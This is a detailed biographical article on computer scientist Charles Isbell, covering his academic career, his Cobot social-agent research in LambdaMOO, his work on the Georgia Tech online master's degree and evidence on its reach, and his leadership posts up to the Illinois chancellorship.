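# Charles Isbell: his career and how he came to speak on accountability in machine learning

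## Education, posts and honours

Charles Lee Isbell Jr. is an American computer scientist who has been the eleventh chancellor of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign since August 2025. He works in machine learning, the practice of building programs by fitting them to data or experience instead of writing every rule by hand. He specializes in interactive machine learning, which deals with programs that learn from, and act among, people and other programs. He spent most of his career at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta, first as a student and later, for twenty-one years, as a professor and administrator. Outside his research area, he is known mainly for his part in a low-cost online master's degree in computer science and for his argument that machine learning researchers must answer for what their systems do.

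### From Georgia Tech to AT&T Labs

Georgia Tech did not yet have a separate college of computing when Isbell arrived as an undergraduate, according to the university's *Isbell Begins Term as Dean of Computing*. He earned his bachelor's degree in information and computer science there in 1990. Isbell records in his curriculum vitae that he represented the university as its most outstanding student at the state of Georgia's Academic Recognition Day that year.

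He went on to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he earned a master's degree in 1993 and a doctorate in 1998, both in electrical engineering and computer science. Paul Viola and the roboticist Rodney Brooks supervised his doctoral work on text retrieval. He studied at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (the AI Lab), which is named in his own CV and in *Charles Isbell*, a biography from NITRD, the US government's programme for coordinating computing research. Some accounts place him at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), but MIT created CSAIL in 2003, five years after he had left, by merging the AI Lab with its Laboratory for Computer Science.

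Isbell lists two fellowships that supported him as a graduate student. He held a National Science Foundation fellowship from 1990 to 1994 and Bell Labs' AT&T Cooperative Research Fellowship from 1990 to 1998, his whole time at MIT.

In 1998 he joined AT&T Labs, the research arm that AT&T kept after it spun off most of Bell Labs in 1996. He worked there as a research scientist until 2002, and he and his colleagues built the software agent Cobot during that time. He also spent part of 2002 as a visiting scholar at the University of Pennsylvania.

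### Two decades at Georgia Tech

Isbell returned to Georgia Tech in the autumn of 2002 as an assistant professor in the College of Computing, and moved into administration after earning tenure. According to *Charles Isbell*, a UW–Madison biography from his time there, he became associate dean in 2008, senior associate dean in 2012, executive associate dean in 2017 and dean in July 2019. He was also promoted to associate professor in 2008 and full professor in 2012.

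As associate dean, Isbell oversaw undergraduate and graduate education. The senior post added responsibility for hiring, promotion, strategy and much of the college's daily business, according to Georgia Tech's announcement of the appointment. Zvi Galil, then the dean, said Isbell had already been doing the work unofficially for some time.

On 1 April 2019, Georgia Tech announced that Charles Isbell would be the fourth dean of its College of Computing (*Charles Isbell Named Dean of College of Computing*, 2019). He was chosen in a nationwide search and was the first internal candidate to get the post, though he described his rise as "I just kept volunteering" and "Then one day I woke up as dean." He started on 1 July.

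### Provost and chancellor

Isbell's last day at Georgia Tech was 31 July 2023, according to Georgia Tech's *Charles Isbell Named Provost at University of Wisconsin-Madison*, and he began as provost in Wisconsin the next day. A provost is a university's chief academic officer and ranks second to its head. Bump (2023), in *Charles Lee Isbell Jr. named UW–Madison provost*, reports that Wisconsin's provost oversees, among other things, 13 schools and colleges, enrolment, the libraries and the state's public broadcaster. A 16-member committee had screened the applicants and sent four finalists to the chancellor, Jennifer Mnookin, who chose Isbell.

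He stayed just under two years. This was not unusual for the office, whose holders tend to move on to other posts. His two immediate predecessors had left to become university presidents.

At Illinois, a chancellor heads a single campus. Elsewhere in the United States the title can mean the head of a whole state system, and in Britain a university's chancellor is a ceremonial figure. A president runs the Illinois system of three universities, and under him each chancellor serves as "the chief executive officer for the campus", according to the University of Illinois' *Key Passages from the University Statutes*. The University of Illinois System says each chancellor is also a vice president of the system, so Isbell holds both titles.

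Isbell formally became chancellor of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign on 1 August 2025, after about two weeks on full salary as chancellor designate. The trustees approved this arrangement on 9 June, according to the minutes, *Special Meeting of the Board of Trustees of the University of Illinois* (University of Illinois Board of Trustees, 2025). He was to be designate from 16 to 31 July, while his predecessor, Robert Jones, finished his term. The public announcement of 5 June, *Charles Lee Isbell Jr. named chancellor at University of Illinois Urbana‑Champaign* (University of Illinois Foundation, 2025), gives the same two dates, and committee minutes of 16 July (University of Illinois Board of Trustees, 2025) still list him as designate. Two other sources date the start of his chancellorship to July. His official biography, *Charles L. Isbell Jr* (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign),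 gives July 2025, and *Isbell named University of Illinois chancellor* (Lucas, 2025), from Wisconsin, gives an effective date of 16 July.

The appointment followed a six-month national search, and no trustee voted against it. The board set his salary at $900,000 a year, with another $400,000 in deferred pay if he remains in the post through 15 July 2030. He serves at the direction of the system's president and has no tenure as an administrator. The terms also included an unpaid professorship in the university's school of computing, up to $100,000 to move his research programme from Wisconsin, and $100,000 a year for five years to continue it.

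### Honours

Isbell's first awards as a professor were for research promise. In 2006 the US Department of Defense chose him for its Computer Science Study Group, a scheme for young investigators. In 2007 the NSF gave him its CAREER award for early-career faculty. From 2010 to 2012 he was a Kavli Fellow of the National Academy of Sciences, a distinction for outstanding young scientists who take part in the academy's Frontiers of Science symposia. He also chaired the organising committee for one of these symposia.

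The two big professional societies in his field then elected him a fellow within about a year of each other. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest computing society, made him one of 56 new fellows for 2018. It limits the rank to fewer than 1% of its members. Its citation, quoted in Georgia Tech's *Computing Professors Recognized With Prestigious ACM Fellowships* (2018), credits him with contributions to interactive machine learning and "to increasing access and diversity in computing". The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) elected him in 2019 for his work on interactive machine learning, computing education and, again, increasing access and diversity.

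Both societies cited Isbell's research area together with his work on who gets to study computing. AAAI elected seven fellows in 2019, and its citations for the other six mentioned only research. However, it had praised Nancy Amato's leadership in broadening participation the year before, and by 2021 three of its ten citations included access, equity or participation. AAAI counts leadership through educational programmes when it selects fellows, so the wording reflects its stated criteria as well as Isbell's record.

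In April 2021, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, an honorary society, elected Isbell in its computer sciences category. He was one of 252 new members that year. Georgia Tech's *Deans Husbands Fealing, Isbell Elected to American Academy of Arts and Sciences* (2021) lists his category but gives no specific reason for his election.

Since then the awards have leaned heavily towards access, teaching and service. AAAI gave him its Distinguished Service Award in 2021 for his work in professional organisations and for widening access to AI and computing. In 2023 the Computing Research Association, or CRA, gave him its A. Nico Habermann Award, and it was unusually specific about why:

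- He launched the LEAP Alliance, which tries to diversify the professors who teach computing as a way of diversifying their students.
- His work on the online master's degree brought more non-traditional students into the field.
- As an adviser to the NSF's computing directorate, he helped to shape its strategic plan for broadening participation.
- He helped lead a report to Congress that argued for shared accountability among researchers, their institutions and the NSF.

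That last item is about accountability for equal opportunity in science, not for how computer systems behave, but the idea of making specific people answerable for results is much the same.

He also received the Richard A. Tapia Award in 2023 for scientific scholarship, civic science and diversifying computing. The Tapia Conference's *Charles Isbell* highlights his reliance on data in that work and his role as founding executive director of Georgia Tech's Constellations Center for Equity in Computing.

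Isbell and Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University and his long-time collaborator, jointly received the 2024 Patrick Henry Winston Outstanding Educator Award. The committee praised their online courses and entertaining public outreach, as Brown CS News reported in *Michael Littman Receives The AAAI/EAAI Patrick Henry Winston Outstanding Educator Award* (2023). More than 100,000 students had taken their free courses on the teaching platform Udacity. The nomination also cited a music video, modelled on Michael Jackson's "Thriller", about overfitting, which occurs when a program matches its examples so closely that it does badly on anything new. Isbell also received a lifetime achievement award from the National Society of Black Engineers in 2024.

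### Machine learning, bias and accountability

A bank that wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan could ask a programmer to write the rules, such as refusing anyone below a certain income or anyone with two missed payments. With machine learning, the programmer instead collects records of past loans, each with the applicant's details and whether the borrower repaid. These records are called the training data. A learning algorithm starts with a formula full of adjustable numbers. It repeatedly compares the formula's predictions with what happened and changes the numbers to reduce the error. The resulting program uses rules that nobody wrote and that depend on what was in the records.

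Algorithmic bias means systematically worse or unfair results from a computer system for some groups of people. It can arise without ill will. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 applicants belong to one group and 100 to another, and that the training data have the same proportions. The program might misjudge 2% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one, which makes 18 plus 20, or 38 mistakes per 1,000 applicants. A designer who checks only the overall error rate will see 3.8% and may well be satisfied, even though someone in the smaller group is ten times as likely to be misjudged.

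A program can also learn prejudice from past decisions. If loan officers used to turn down good applicants from one neighbourhood, a program that learns to imitate them will do the same. Deleting the column for race may not help, because a postcode can carry much of the same information.

Accountability is the duty of those who build or deploy a system to explain its decisions, answer for its harms and correct them. At the bank, this would mean giving a rejected applicant a reason, making good a wrongful refusal and then fixing the program. Machine learning makes this harder because there may be no written rule to point to, and the people who gathered the records, designed the algorithm and put it to use can each blame the others. In 2022 Isbell co-chaired FAccT, the ACM's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. In his CV he describes his approach as building systems "in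 a responsible way that involves all affected constituencies".

The loan program learns from a fixed set of records, whereas in interactive machine learning the people who teach the program are present, react to what it does and may disagree about what it should do. Isbell told a House of Representatives subcommittee in February 2018 that although he tended to focus on statistical machine learning, his real passion was artificial intelligence, because he liked to build large integrated systems. His CV says the common aim of his research is to develop programs that keep learning throughout their lives among thousands of other intelligent agents, including humans.

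## Cobot and research on machines that learn from people

Isbell wrote his doctoral thesis, *Sparse multi-level representations for text retrieval* (1998), on the problem of finding the documents that match a request. The classical method treats a document as a list of word counts and does the same with the user's query. To score a document, the search program multiplies the two counts for each word and adds up the results:

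score(q, d) = Σ q(w) × d(w), summed over every word w

In *Restructuring Sparse High Dimensional Data for Effective Retrieval*, Isbell and Viola write that a central difficulty of document retrieval is that the presence or absence of a word does not settle whether a document is relevant. In a search for "Mandela South Africa", for example, a report on football in South Carolina that uses the word "South" four times scores 4, while an article about the end of apartheid that uses none of the three words scores 0.

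To address this, they compared documents by topic. They assumed that a text draws on independent topics and that each topic has its own words, so that "Mandela" and "Africa" tend to appear together. Their program built sets of highly related words, described each document and each query by its distance from those sets, and counted how many sets the two had in common. The apartheid article can then match the query without sharing a word with it. Isbell and Viola reported that this improved retrieval significantly.

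His other project from those years was much simpler. In 1990 he got fed up with people barging into a discussion group on African American culture to start fights. The group was on Usenet, a network of discussion boards older than the web. He bought a black history calendar and began posting historical facts online on 1 January 1991, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Database Is Black History in the Making* (2001). In 1993 he turned the collection into a website, the Black History Database, which visitors could search by date or subject. By 2001 he had about 1,200 messages from readers still to get through. He could tell the site was popular because other sites copied his entries, typos included. He wanted readers to add material so that the database would not reflect anyone's agenda.

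### A program in the Living Room

At AT&T Labs, Isbell joined another online community, this time to put a program in it. The community was LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world that Pavel Curtis had founded at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990. Users moved through the rooms of an imaginary mansion, talked to whoever else was in the room and acted by typing verbs. If someone typed "comfort buster", everyone in the room read that the user had comforted Buster. Users could also invent verbs and objects. Many had known each other for years.

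Isbell spent several months there as a character called HFh, making friends and raising the idea of a software agent, a program that acts on its own. The agent, Cobot, began running there in September 1999. Isbell built it with Michael Kearns, who was his boss, and with Satinder Singh, Peter Stone and Dave Kormann. Christian Shelton joined them for the later work on learning.

Cobot connected like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public room that usually held five to twenty people. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) write in *Cobot in LambdaMOO* that it was little more than furniture at first. It answered one or two questions about why it was there, and people addressed it in about 3 of every 1,000 events in the room.

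Cobot also counted the verbs that each user it encountered used and the verbs that others used on them. It kept the same counts for each pair of users it saw interact. After a month, the researchers let users query the results to find out who their main "playmates" were, who acted like them, or how they stood with a particular person. Interactions with Cobot jumped to more than 50 per 1,000 events, over twice as many as for the next most popular character.

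The measure of who acted like whom came straight from text retrieval. Cobot treated a person as a list of verb counts, much as a search program treats a document as a list of word counts, and calculated the cosine of the angle between two lists:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A user with 30 hugs and 10 waves has a similarity of 1 to a user with 60 hugs and 20 waves, because the proportions are the same, but a similarity of 0.6 to a user with 10 hugs and 30 waves. Very common verbs can dominate the comparison. Isbell's character was 95.9% similar to a user called Buster, but only 58.3% similar once Cobot ignored common speech verbs.

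People began to act on these numbers. Some competed to climb Cobot's list of playmates or to become the "most hugged". One user said his strategy was to ask who was like him and then start a conversation with that person. Another learned that a friend was 7th on his list while he was only 19th on hers, and told her that he couldn't play with her so much any more. The researchers had not expected such strong effects.

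Cobot's small talk was cruder. The program compared a user's words with sentences in a few long documents and replied with one that matched, choosing closer matches more often. The first document was the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, and one user soon accused Isbell of turning the bot into a communist. Users seemed to forget the senseless replies and remember the apt ones.

### Learning from reward and punishment

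Up to this point Cobot mostly spoke when spoken to. The researchers wanted it to act without being prompted, but they doubted that anyone could write rules for when an introduction or a joke would be welcome there. They turned to reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The designer specifies the state (what the program can observe about its situation), a set of actions, and the reward (a number that arrives after an action). The program then learns a policy, which gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

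Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2000), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, gave Cobot nine actions and had it choose one every few minutes:

- say nothing
- start a conversation about sports or politics, either by proposing the subject or by quoting the *Boston Globe* (four actions)
- start a "roll call", a local game in which someone announces a sentiment and everyone who shares it joins in (two actions)
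- remark on the mood of the room
- introduce two users it had not seen interact

Any user could type "reward" or "punish", and Cobot applied the feedback to its most recent action of this kind. Hugs and spankings, which users had been giving it all along, also counted but carried less weight. Some users rewarded or punished its ordinary replies by mistake, which added noise to the feedback.

The state consisted of numbers called features, including how active a user was, how many of the user's usual companions were present, what sort of verbs people had been using, and whether there had been a recent roll call. For every feature, the program kept a weight for each of the nine actions. A positive weight made the action more likely when the feature was present, and a negative one made it less likely. One feature was always 1 while the user was in the room, so its weights recorded what that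 person liked regardless of circumstances.

The researchers gave each user a separate learner and mixed the policies of whoever was present. A single learner trained on everybody's feedback would have had to learn that it matters who is in the room, and 250 people can be present or absent in 2²⁵⁰ combinations, while Cobot was getting fewer than 700 training examples a month.

The researchers also expected a few users to train Cobot far more than the rest, and did not want them to dominate its behavior. For example, one person might want a roll call 99% of the time, while another has no preference among Cobot's nine actions. Two of those actions are roll calls, so the second person's policy would choose one 22% of the time. If Cobot averaged the two policies, it would start a roll call about 61% of the time. With nine indifferent people in the room instead of one, the figure would drop to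 about 30%.

The experiment ran from 10 May to 10 October 2000. Cobot took 63,123 actions on its own initiative and received feedback on 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. 254 users took part, but 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. For most users, the learned policy stayed close to choosing actions at random.

Cobot did learn the preferences of a few users. The most dedicated, User M, gave feedback on 594 actions, and Cobot learned to choose roll calls for M with probability 0.99. For User S, who gave feedback 69 times, it learned to comment on the mood of the room with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 by chance. The researchers measured each policy's entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each action. Entropy is 0 if the program always does the same thing and about 2.2 if all nine actions are equally likely. M's policy had an entropy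 of 0.03 and S's had 1.93, so S's preferences were fairly mild. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards these users' preferences when they came in and went back when they left.

Some preferences also depended on the situation. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had been several in a row. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was generally alone, and trained it to behave differently there.

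By the standard test, though, Cobot did poorly. A learning program should earn more reward over time, and Cobot's average reward fell. Isbell and his colleagues argue that the test was at fault. People get bored, so an action they enjoy at first may later annoy them. Users also saw no need to keep giving Cobot feedback once it behaved as they wished. Users M and S both gave less feedback as the experiment went on, even though Cobot had learned what they liked.

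That is convincing for M and S, but much weaker for the other 252 users. Praise and punishment together became rarer, which could mean that users were content or that they had lost interest. Nobody could rerun the experiment to find out, because the community could not be recreated. Still, the problem is a real one for interactive machine learning in general, because reinforcement learning usually relies on a consistent, automatic source of reward, whereas people tire and change their minds. The work won Isbell and his co-authors a best-paper award in 2001.

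### Being recorded

Several users raised questions about privacy early on, some jokingly and some seriously. The Living Room was a public place and most users kept their real identities to themselves, but Isbell and his colleagues still built in safeguards. Cobot counted only events in its presence and did not repeat them word for word. Users could generally ask only about themselves, and Cobot whispered the answer unless they asked it to speak aloud. They could also use an opt-out verb to remove themselves from the statistics, though Cobot could still talk to them.

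These were sensible precautions, but anyone who did nothing was still counted. The 2006 article also includes a map of who interacted with whom, labeled with hundreds of character names.

Users also complained about noise, since some people repeatedly queried Cobot aloud. The researchers gave everyone a command that silenced it for a while, and they let a group of regulars tell it to ignore particular users. They called it "debatable whether such users or Cobot are to blame" for the flood of text. This leaves out the researchers themselves, who built Cobot, although they did take on fixing the problem. Some female characters thought Cobot was drawing more young men to the room, but the researchers could not tell whether this was true.

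### Remote controls and hidden state

Isbell later tried the same sort of counting on his own household. His house was fully wired, and he recorded the infrared signals from his remote controls to see whether he could predict the next button press. He described the method as "very simple and stupid" in his solo episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2020. The program counted how often each button followed the current one and predicted the most frequent. If "play" had followed "power" on eight evenings out of ten, it would predict "play" after "power".

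Isbell said the program predicted the correct button 93% of the time. Its accuracy rose to about 99% when it only had to predict a group of related buttons, such as the number keys, and it found those groups from behaviour alone. He said two days of data could be enough if they were the right two days, such as a weekend, and that his students repeated the work with many other people.

Isbell recalled these percentages many years later. *From devices to tasks* (Isbell, Omojokun and Pierce, 2004) presents research on the same problem of predicting what people want from their appliances. High accuracy is also less surprising than it sounds, since someone turning up the volume will often press the same button several times in a row. Isbell still drew the broad lesson that people are easy to predict and hate being told so.

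In the same interview, he said a machine could go further and gradually move people from one cluster of ideas to a neighbouring one, provided a designer had already mapped the clusters and given them meaning. He thought it was harder to get people to notice that they were using the same words for different things.

Counting works when the last button is enough to predict what comes next, but often something that matters is hidden. For example, a machine with no display might give out a drink only after two coins. It seems random to someone who looks only at the latest event, but someone who remembers the earlier coins can predict it perfectly. Holmes and Isbell (2006), in *Looping Suffix Tree-Based Inference of Partially Observable Hidden State*, studied environments of this kind, where the hidden state follows fixed rules. Their program arranges its experience in a tree that branches on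 the latest event, then on the one before it, and so on. Some histories can go on indefinitely without affecting the prediction, such as repeated presses of a dead button, so the tree can loop back to an earlier branch instead of growing forever. Holmes and Isbell proved that a finite tree of this kind always exists and predicts perfectly, and that their algorithm finds it given enough experience.

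This paper also won a prize, but its result has little bearing on Cobot's users, whose boredom followed no fixed rule. The algorithm was also hard to reproduce. *Finding hidden state* (2013), a master's thesis at Washington State University, reports that the published description was ambiguous and that there was no reference code, so it tests two versions. Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter (2013) extended the idea in *Feature Reinforcement Learning using Looping Suffix Trees*, using such trees in a reinforcement learning program that beat a type of neural network on a maze requiring long memory.

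### Meeting Michael Littman

Isbell met Michael Littman when Littman, then a professor at Duke University, came to AT&T Labs to interview for a job. They told the story in *Charles Isbell and Michael Littman*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast released in December 2020. Littman thought his talk had gone so badly that he told Kearns he could leave at lunchtime. He then had to sit in Isbell's office on a chair lower than Isbell's, and came away sure that Isbell disliked him. Isbell says that he liked Littman and that everyone already knew Littman would get the job.

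Isbell and Littman did little research together at AT&T. They became close after the company laid them off, while they were still on the payroll and looking for other work. Ron Brachman, a more senior manager, tried to save a few jobs by asking Isbell, Littman and Stone to build an automated assistant that could help with a person's calendar, but they ran out of time. Brachman later started a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, that led to Apple's assistant Siri. Littman jokes that he and Isbell "kind of helped birth Siri", though by his account their project went nowhere at AT&T.

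Isbell has said that working at the laboratory was probably the best job he ever had. He described it as a university without students, where he could walk out of his office into an argument about how to prove something. After he moved to Georgia Tech, he and Littman texted almost every day, and he eventually asked Littman to teach an online machine learning course with him.

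## The online master's degree and university leadership

Isbell's first large project in education was Threads, a way of organising Georgia Tech's undergraduate degree in computer science. He and other faculty members created it while he was still an assistant professor. The college was short of students at the time. It had 1,557 computer science majors in autumn 2001, soon after the dot-com crash, and fewer than half as many six years later, according to Georgia Tech's *Groundbreaking Threads Curriculum Marks 10th Anniversary in 2017* (2017).

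Computer science students traditionally spend two years on general skills before applying them to their own goals, according to Georgia Tech's *Threads*. Under the new curriculum, which began in autumn 2006, they combine general courses with courses in the areas that interest them. Each thread is a set of related courses on a theme such as devices, media, intelligence or people. Students pick two of the eight threads, and each of the 28 possible pairs leads to an accredited degree in computer science.

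A student who wants to work in computer security, for example, might choose the information and people threads. The first covers how computers store, encode and transmit data, and the second covers how people use technology and how to run experiments with human subjects. If she took only the first, she might design a password rule that no hacker can beat but that leads users to write their passwords on sticky notes. Georgia Tech's *Bachelor of Science in Computer Science* recommends this pair to people who want to build secure systems that others can use.

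In Georgia Tech's announcement of Threads, Isbell said the college also expected it to attract and keep more women and more students from under-represented groups.

### How the online degree works

Unlike Threads, Georgia Tech's Online Master of Science in Computer Science (OMSCS) is for students who can't come to Atlanta or can't afford to. In *Keeping College Within Reach*, his written testimony to a House of Representatives education subcommittee, Isbell (2013) credited the idea to Zvi Galil, then his dean, and Sebastian Thrun, the founder of Udacity. They came up with it in autumn 2012, Georgia Tech announced the program the following May, and the first students started in January 2014.

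Students take ten courses, usually one or two a term, and typically finish in six or seven terms, as Goodman, Melkers and Pallais explain in *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (2019). They watch the lectures whenever they like but have the same kinds of assignments and deadlines as students on campus. They take monitored exams within a set period. Most discussion happens in online forums, where other students, teaching assistants and professors answer questions. Each assistant looks after about 50 students. One assistant, Jill, was a program that Professor Ashok Goel had built with IBM's Watson technology, which the students learned only late in the term. The degree's name does not include the word "online".

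The college told applicants that it preferred a grade point average of at least 3.0 out of 4 but would consider people with a lower one. It admitted 61% of online applicants in the first three years, compared with 13% for the campus degree.

Isbell told the subcommittee that the college had set the price by adding up its costs and assuming a few thousand students. It aimed for less than $10,000, hoped for as little as $4,000 and ended up at about $6,600, according to the hearing transcript on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site. People usually compare this with the $45,000 that the campus degree cost at the time, but that was the price for students from outside Georgia. Residents of the state have always had a smaller saving to make, as Georgia Tech's tuition rates per credit hour for autumn 2026 show:

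| Student | Online | On campus |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia resident | $227 | $607 |
| From another US state | $236 | $1,341 |
| From outside the US | $248 | $1,379 |

Fees have risen much faster than tuition. In autumn 2025, tuition was $225 per credit hour and the fee was $129 a term, according to Georgia Tech's *Online Master of Science in Computer Science (OMSCS) Tuition and Fees* (2025). A year later the fee was $212, or $531 for anyone taking four or more credit hours. A Georgia resident taking two three-credit courses paid $1,893 instead of $1,479, and the fee accounted for $402 of the $414 increase. Ten courses taken one at a time would cost $8,930 at the 2026 rates, which is still low for an American master's degree.

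The programme grew from 380 students in its first term to 6,365 by spring 2018, according to Georgia Tech's *Not Your Grandfather's Graduate Degree*. Georgia Tech (2019) counted 9,030 in autumn 2019, about a quarter of the university's students. In late 2020 the TWIML AI Podcast (2020) put the figure at over 11,000. By April 2024 more than 10,000 people had graduated, according to Georgia Tech's *2024 OMSCS Annual Report* (2025).

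### Isbell's part in it

By Isbell's own account, the idea for OMSCS came from Galil and Thrun, and he was Galil's senior associate dean when the college built the programme. He defended it before Congress, taught one of its first courses and, from 2019, ran the college that offered it. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *Breaking Barriers* calls the launch of OMSCS his "most groundbreaking achievement" at Georgia Tech, which gives him too much of the credit.

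Udacity supplied the platform and its method of teaching through short lecture segments with frequent quizzes. AT&T, which had laid Isbell off from its laboratory about a decade earlier, supplied start-up money. In 2013 Isbell put the gift at $2 million, while Goodman and colleagues later put the company's contribution at roughly $4 million. An AT&T human resources executive chaired the advisory board, and the company could propose student projects if the faculty approved them. AT&T also had an interest as an employer, since 23% of the first group of applicants worked there.

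Machine Learning was one of the five courses the college planned for the launch. Isbell and Littman taught it as a conversation in which one explained an idea and the other asked questions, interrupted and made jokes. The course begins with learning from labelled examples, such as the bank's loan records, then moves to finding patterns in data without labels, and ends with reinforcement learning. Anyone could watch the lectures free on Udacity, so students who paid were buying assignments, feedback, exams and a degree.

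Isbell and Littman also make music videos as Smoov and Curly, names their students gave them. One video is "Mean Without a Cluster", a pun on a method that sorts data into groups around their averages. Isbell told WisPolitics' *UW–Madison* (2023) that it was an inside joke they hoped was "funny enough to make people want to understand computer science better".

### Whether it reached new students

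A cheap online degree might just draw people away from other degrees. Goodman, Melkers and Pallais were able to check this because Georgia Tech's admissions officer read the first round of applications in descending order of GPA and stopped making immediate offers after about 500, which put the cutoff at 3.26. Nobody had announced that number, and applicants could not have known it would matter.

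Someone with a GPA of 3.27 should therefore be much like someone with a 3.25, except for having a better chance of admission. Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design. The officer later read the other applications and offered some of those people a later start, so the cutoff changed the odds of admission but did not fully determine who got in.

To measure the effect, the researchers fitted this equation:

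Enrolled = β₀ + β₁ × Above + β₂ × GPA + β₃ × (Above × GPA) + error

"Above" is 1 for applicants at or over the cutoff and 0 for the rest, and "GPA" is the distance from the cutoff. The terms with β₂ and β₃ allow for the fact that people with better grades may be more or less likely to enrol anyway. That leaves β₁ as the sudden jump at 3.26. Among the 1,365 applicants within half a grade point of the cutoff, the results by autumn 2016 were:

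| Outcome | Just below the cutoff | Jump at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to OMSCS | 41% | +19 points |
| Enrolled in OMSCS | 36% | +21 points |
| Enrolled in another programme | 18% | +5 points (not significant) |
| Enrolled in any programme | 51% | +22 points |

If OMSCS had been taking students from other universities, enrolment elsewhere should have dropped at the cutoff, but it did not. Dividing the jump in total enrolment by the jump in admissions (0.223 ÷ 0.187) gives about 1.2 new students for every extra person admitted. The true figure can't be more than 1, so some of this is noise, and with a standard error of 0.4, a figure as low as a half would also fit the data. Even then, many of the students would not otherwise have studied for any degree.

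The online and campus degrees also drew quite different applicants. The average online applicant was a 34-year-old American with a job, while the average campus applicant was a 24-year-old from abroad. Of the nearly 18,000 people who applied to either programme, fewer than 0.2% applied to both.

The degree did much less to change the gender and racial mix. Among US citizens, women made up 13% of online applicants and 17% of campus applicants, while Black and Hispanic people made up 17% of online applicants and 15% of campus applicants. Being above or below the cutoff also made little difference to whether the 243 Black and Hispanic applicants near it got in, so the study can't show whether OMSCS brought new people from those groups into higher education. This matters for Isbell because the citations for several of his honours mention his work on diversity in computing.

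Goodman and colleagues estimated that OMSCS would raise the number of Americans earning a computer science master's degree by about 7%. About 1,170 Americans were enrolling each year, and 62% of those who started in 2014 were still enrolled two years later. If 62% of each year's entrants graduated, there would be about 725 graduates a year, compared with about 11,000 nationally. The programme was too new for the researchers to count actual graduates, and they had no data on earnings. The main result comes from a single intake and from people with fairly good grades, and one of the researchers, Melkers, worked at Georgia Tech.

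### Objections and replies

When Isbell testified in September 2013, classes were four months away and much of what he said was prediction. He acknowledged that there were sceptics on his campus and that some people thought online degrees would devalue higher education. Three-quarters of the college's faculty had supported the plan. He said if Georgia Tech could not make the online degree as rigorous as the campus one, it would stop offering it.

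Georgia Tech later tested this by having graders mark final exams without knowing which students were online. Both groups had taken the same course with the same instructor, and the online students did slightly better. The result is reassuring, but nobody had measured what the students knew beforehand, and online students with ten years of work experience may have started ahead. Other research has generally found that students learn less online, and that weaker students lose the most.

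Suzanne Bonamici, a Democrat from Oregon, worried that online students would not learn to communicate and work in teams. Isbell replied that this was one reason for starting with a master's degree, because most students would already have professional experience. He also expected many to have colleagues nearby who were taking the degree too. "You will have to ask me in a couple years how it worked out," he added. His expectation about colleagues did not hold up very well, as about 44% of applicants in the first three years were the only ones from their employer.

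Rush Holt, a Democrat from New Jersey, asked whether such a cheap degree could last. Isbell answered that a course cost $200,000 to $300,000 to build, which is a lot for 40 students but not for thousands. At $300,000, the cost per student is $7,500 for 40 students and $75 for 4,000. He expected the programme to more than break even with 2,000 to 4,000 students. OMSCS did make money, with net revenues of about $2 million in 2015, and by autumn 2016 it had paid back the college's initial investment.

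Holt had also read that a university curriculum committee had not received a written proposal for the degree. Isbell said this was wrong and that the plan had gone through a faculty vote, the university's committee and the state Board of Regents. He told another member that the accreditor had been helpful, but that its rules were unclear about what it means to own a platform or a curriculum.

John Tierney of Massachusetts asked about students who move in and out of education. Paula Singer of Laureate, a company that runs universities, said that these students need much more support, so teaching them online may cost more. In his written testimony, Isbell had called a master's degree a natural place to start because older students are better at motivating themselves. OMSCS is cheap partly because its students can manage with little individual help, so its success is weak evidence that the same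 model would work for struggling 18-year-olds. Isbell did not claim that it would. He said that online courses were not a "silver bullet" and that Georgia Tech would use them to complement undergraduate teaching, not to replace it.

### Dean, provost and chancellor

OMSCS was already very large when Isbell became dean in 2019. The College of Computing had nearly 20,000 students when Wisconsin appointed him in 2023, according to Bump, but much of that growth had happened under Galil.

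His work with local schools was more his own. Hays (2025) asked him in *Next U of I chancellor talks AI, responding to Trump policies* how he had brought the public into a university before. He said that when he was at school in Atlanta, few of the city's public school pupils went on to Georgia Tech, even though it was only a mile away. As dean, he approached pupils, parents, teachers and principals and invited them in. He said that more of these students applied, enrolled and graduated each year, though he gave no figures. Georgia Tech's Constellations Center, which he had led, worked on the same problem by trying to bring computing courses to pupils whose schools lacked them.

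Isbell described the provost as a convener, someone who gets the right people inside and outside the university working together. This makes it difficult to say which of Wisconsin's decisions were his. Lucas credits him with hiring several deans, advancing a new approach to budgeting and responding to changes in federal funding. Isbell also helped launch the Wisconsin Research, Innovation and Scholarly Excellence (RISE) initiative, whose plans included hiring more faculty in AI. Those appointments are hard to attribute to him, because Lucas credits him only with helping to start the initiative as a whole and names John Zumbrunnen, a political scientist and senior vice provost, as one of its leaders.

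In the June 2025 interview with Hays, Isbell said that AI should be part of the work of every field, including history, medicine and engineering, rather than "a thing that sits over by the side". Illinois would have to educate its students and support its staff to make that possible. In medicine, he said, AI could help researchers discover drugs, and it could model how people behave and help them make better decisions about their health. The second use is close to his research on Cobot and on household remote controls.

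He returned to the subject in an interview at the start of the autumn 2025 term, which the alumni magazine published in January 2026. Asked about growing concern over AI, he cited Amara's Law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. As an example, he said that in the early 1990s people expected internet file-sharing tools to transform science within about three years, which mostly did not happen, while few foresaw what the internet would do to journalism or education. He expected AI to make the world "radically different" within twenty years, and told Illinois Alumni's *From the Top* that everyone shared the job of shaping it to benefit as many people as possible. He did not announce an AI programme, a budget or any rules for using AI on campus in either interview.

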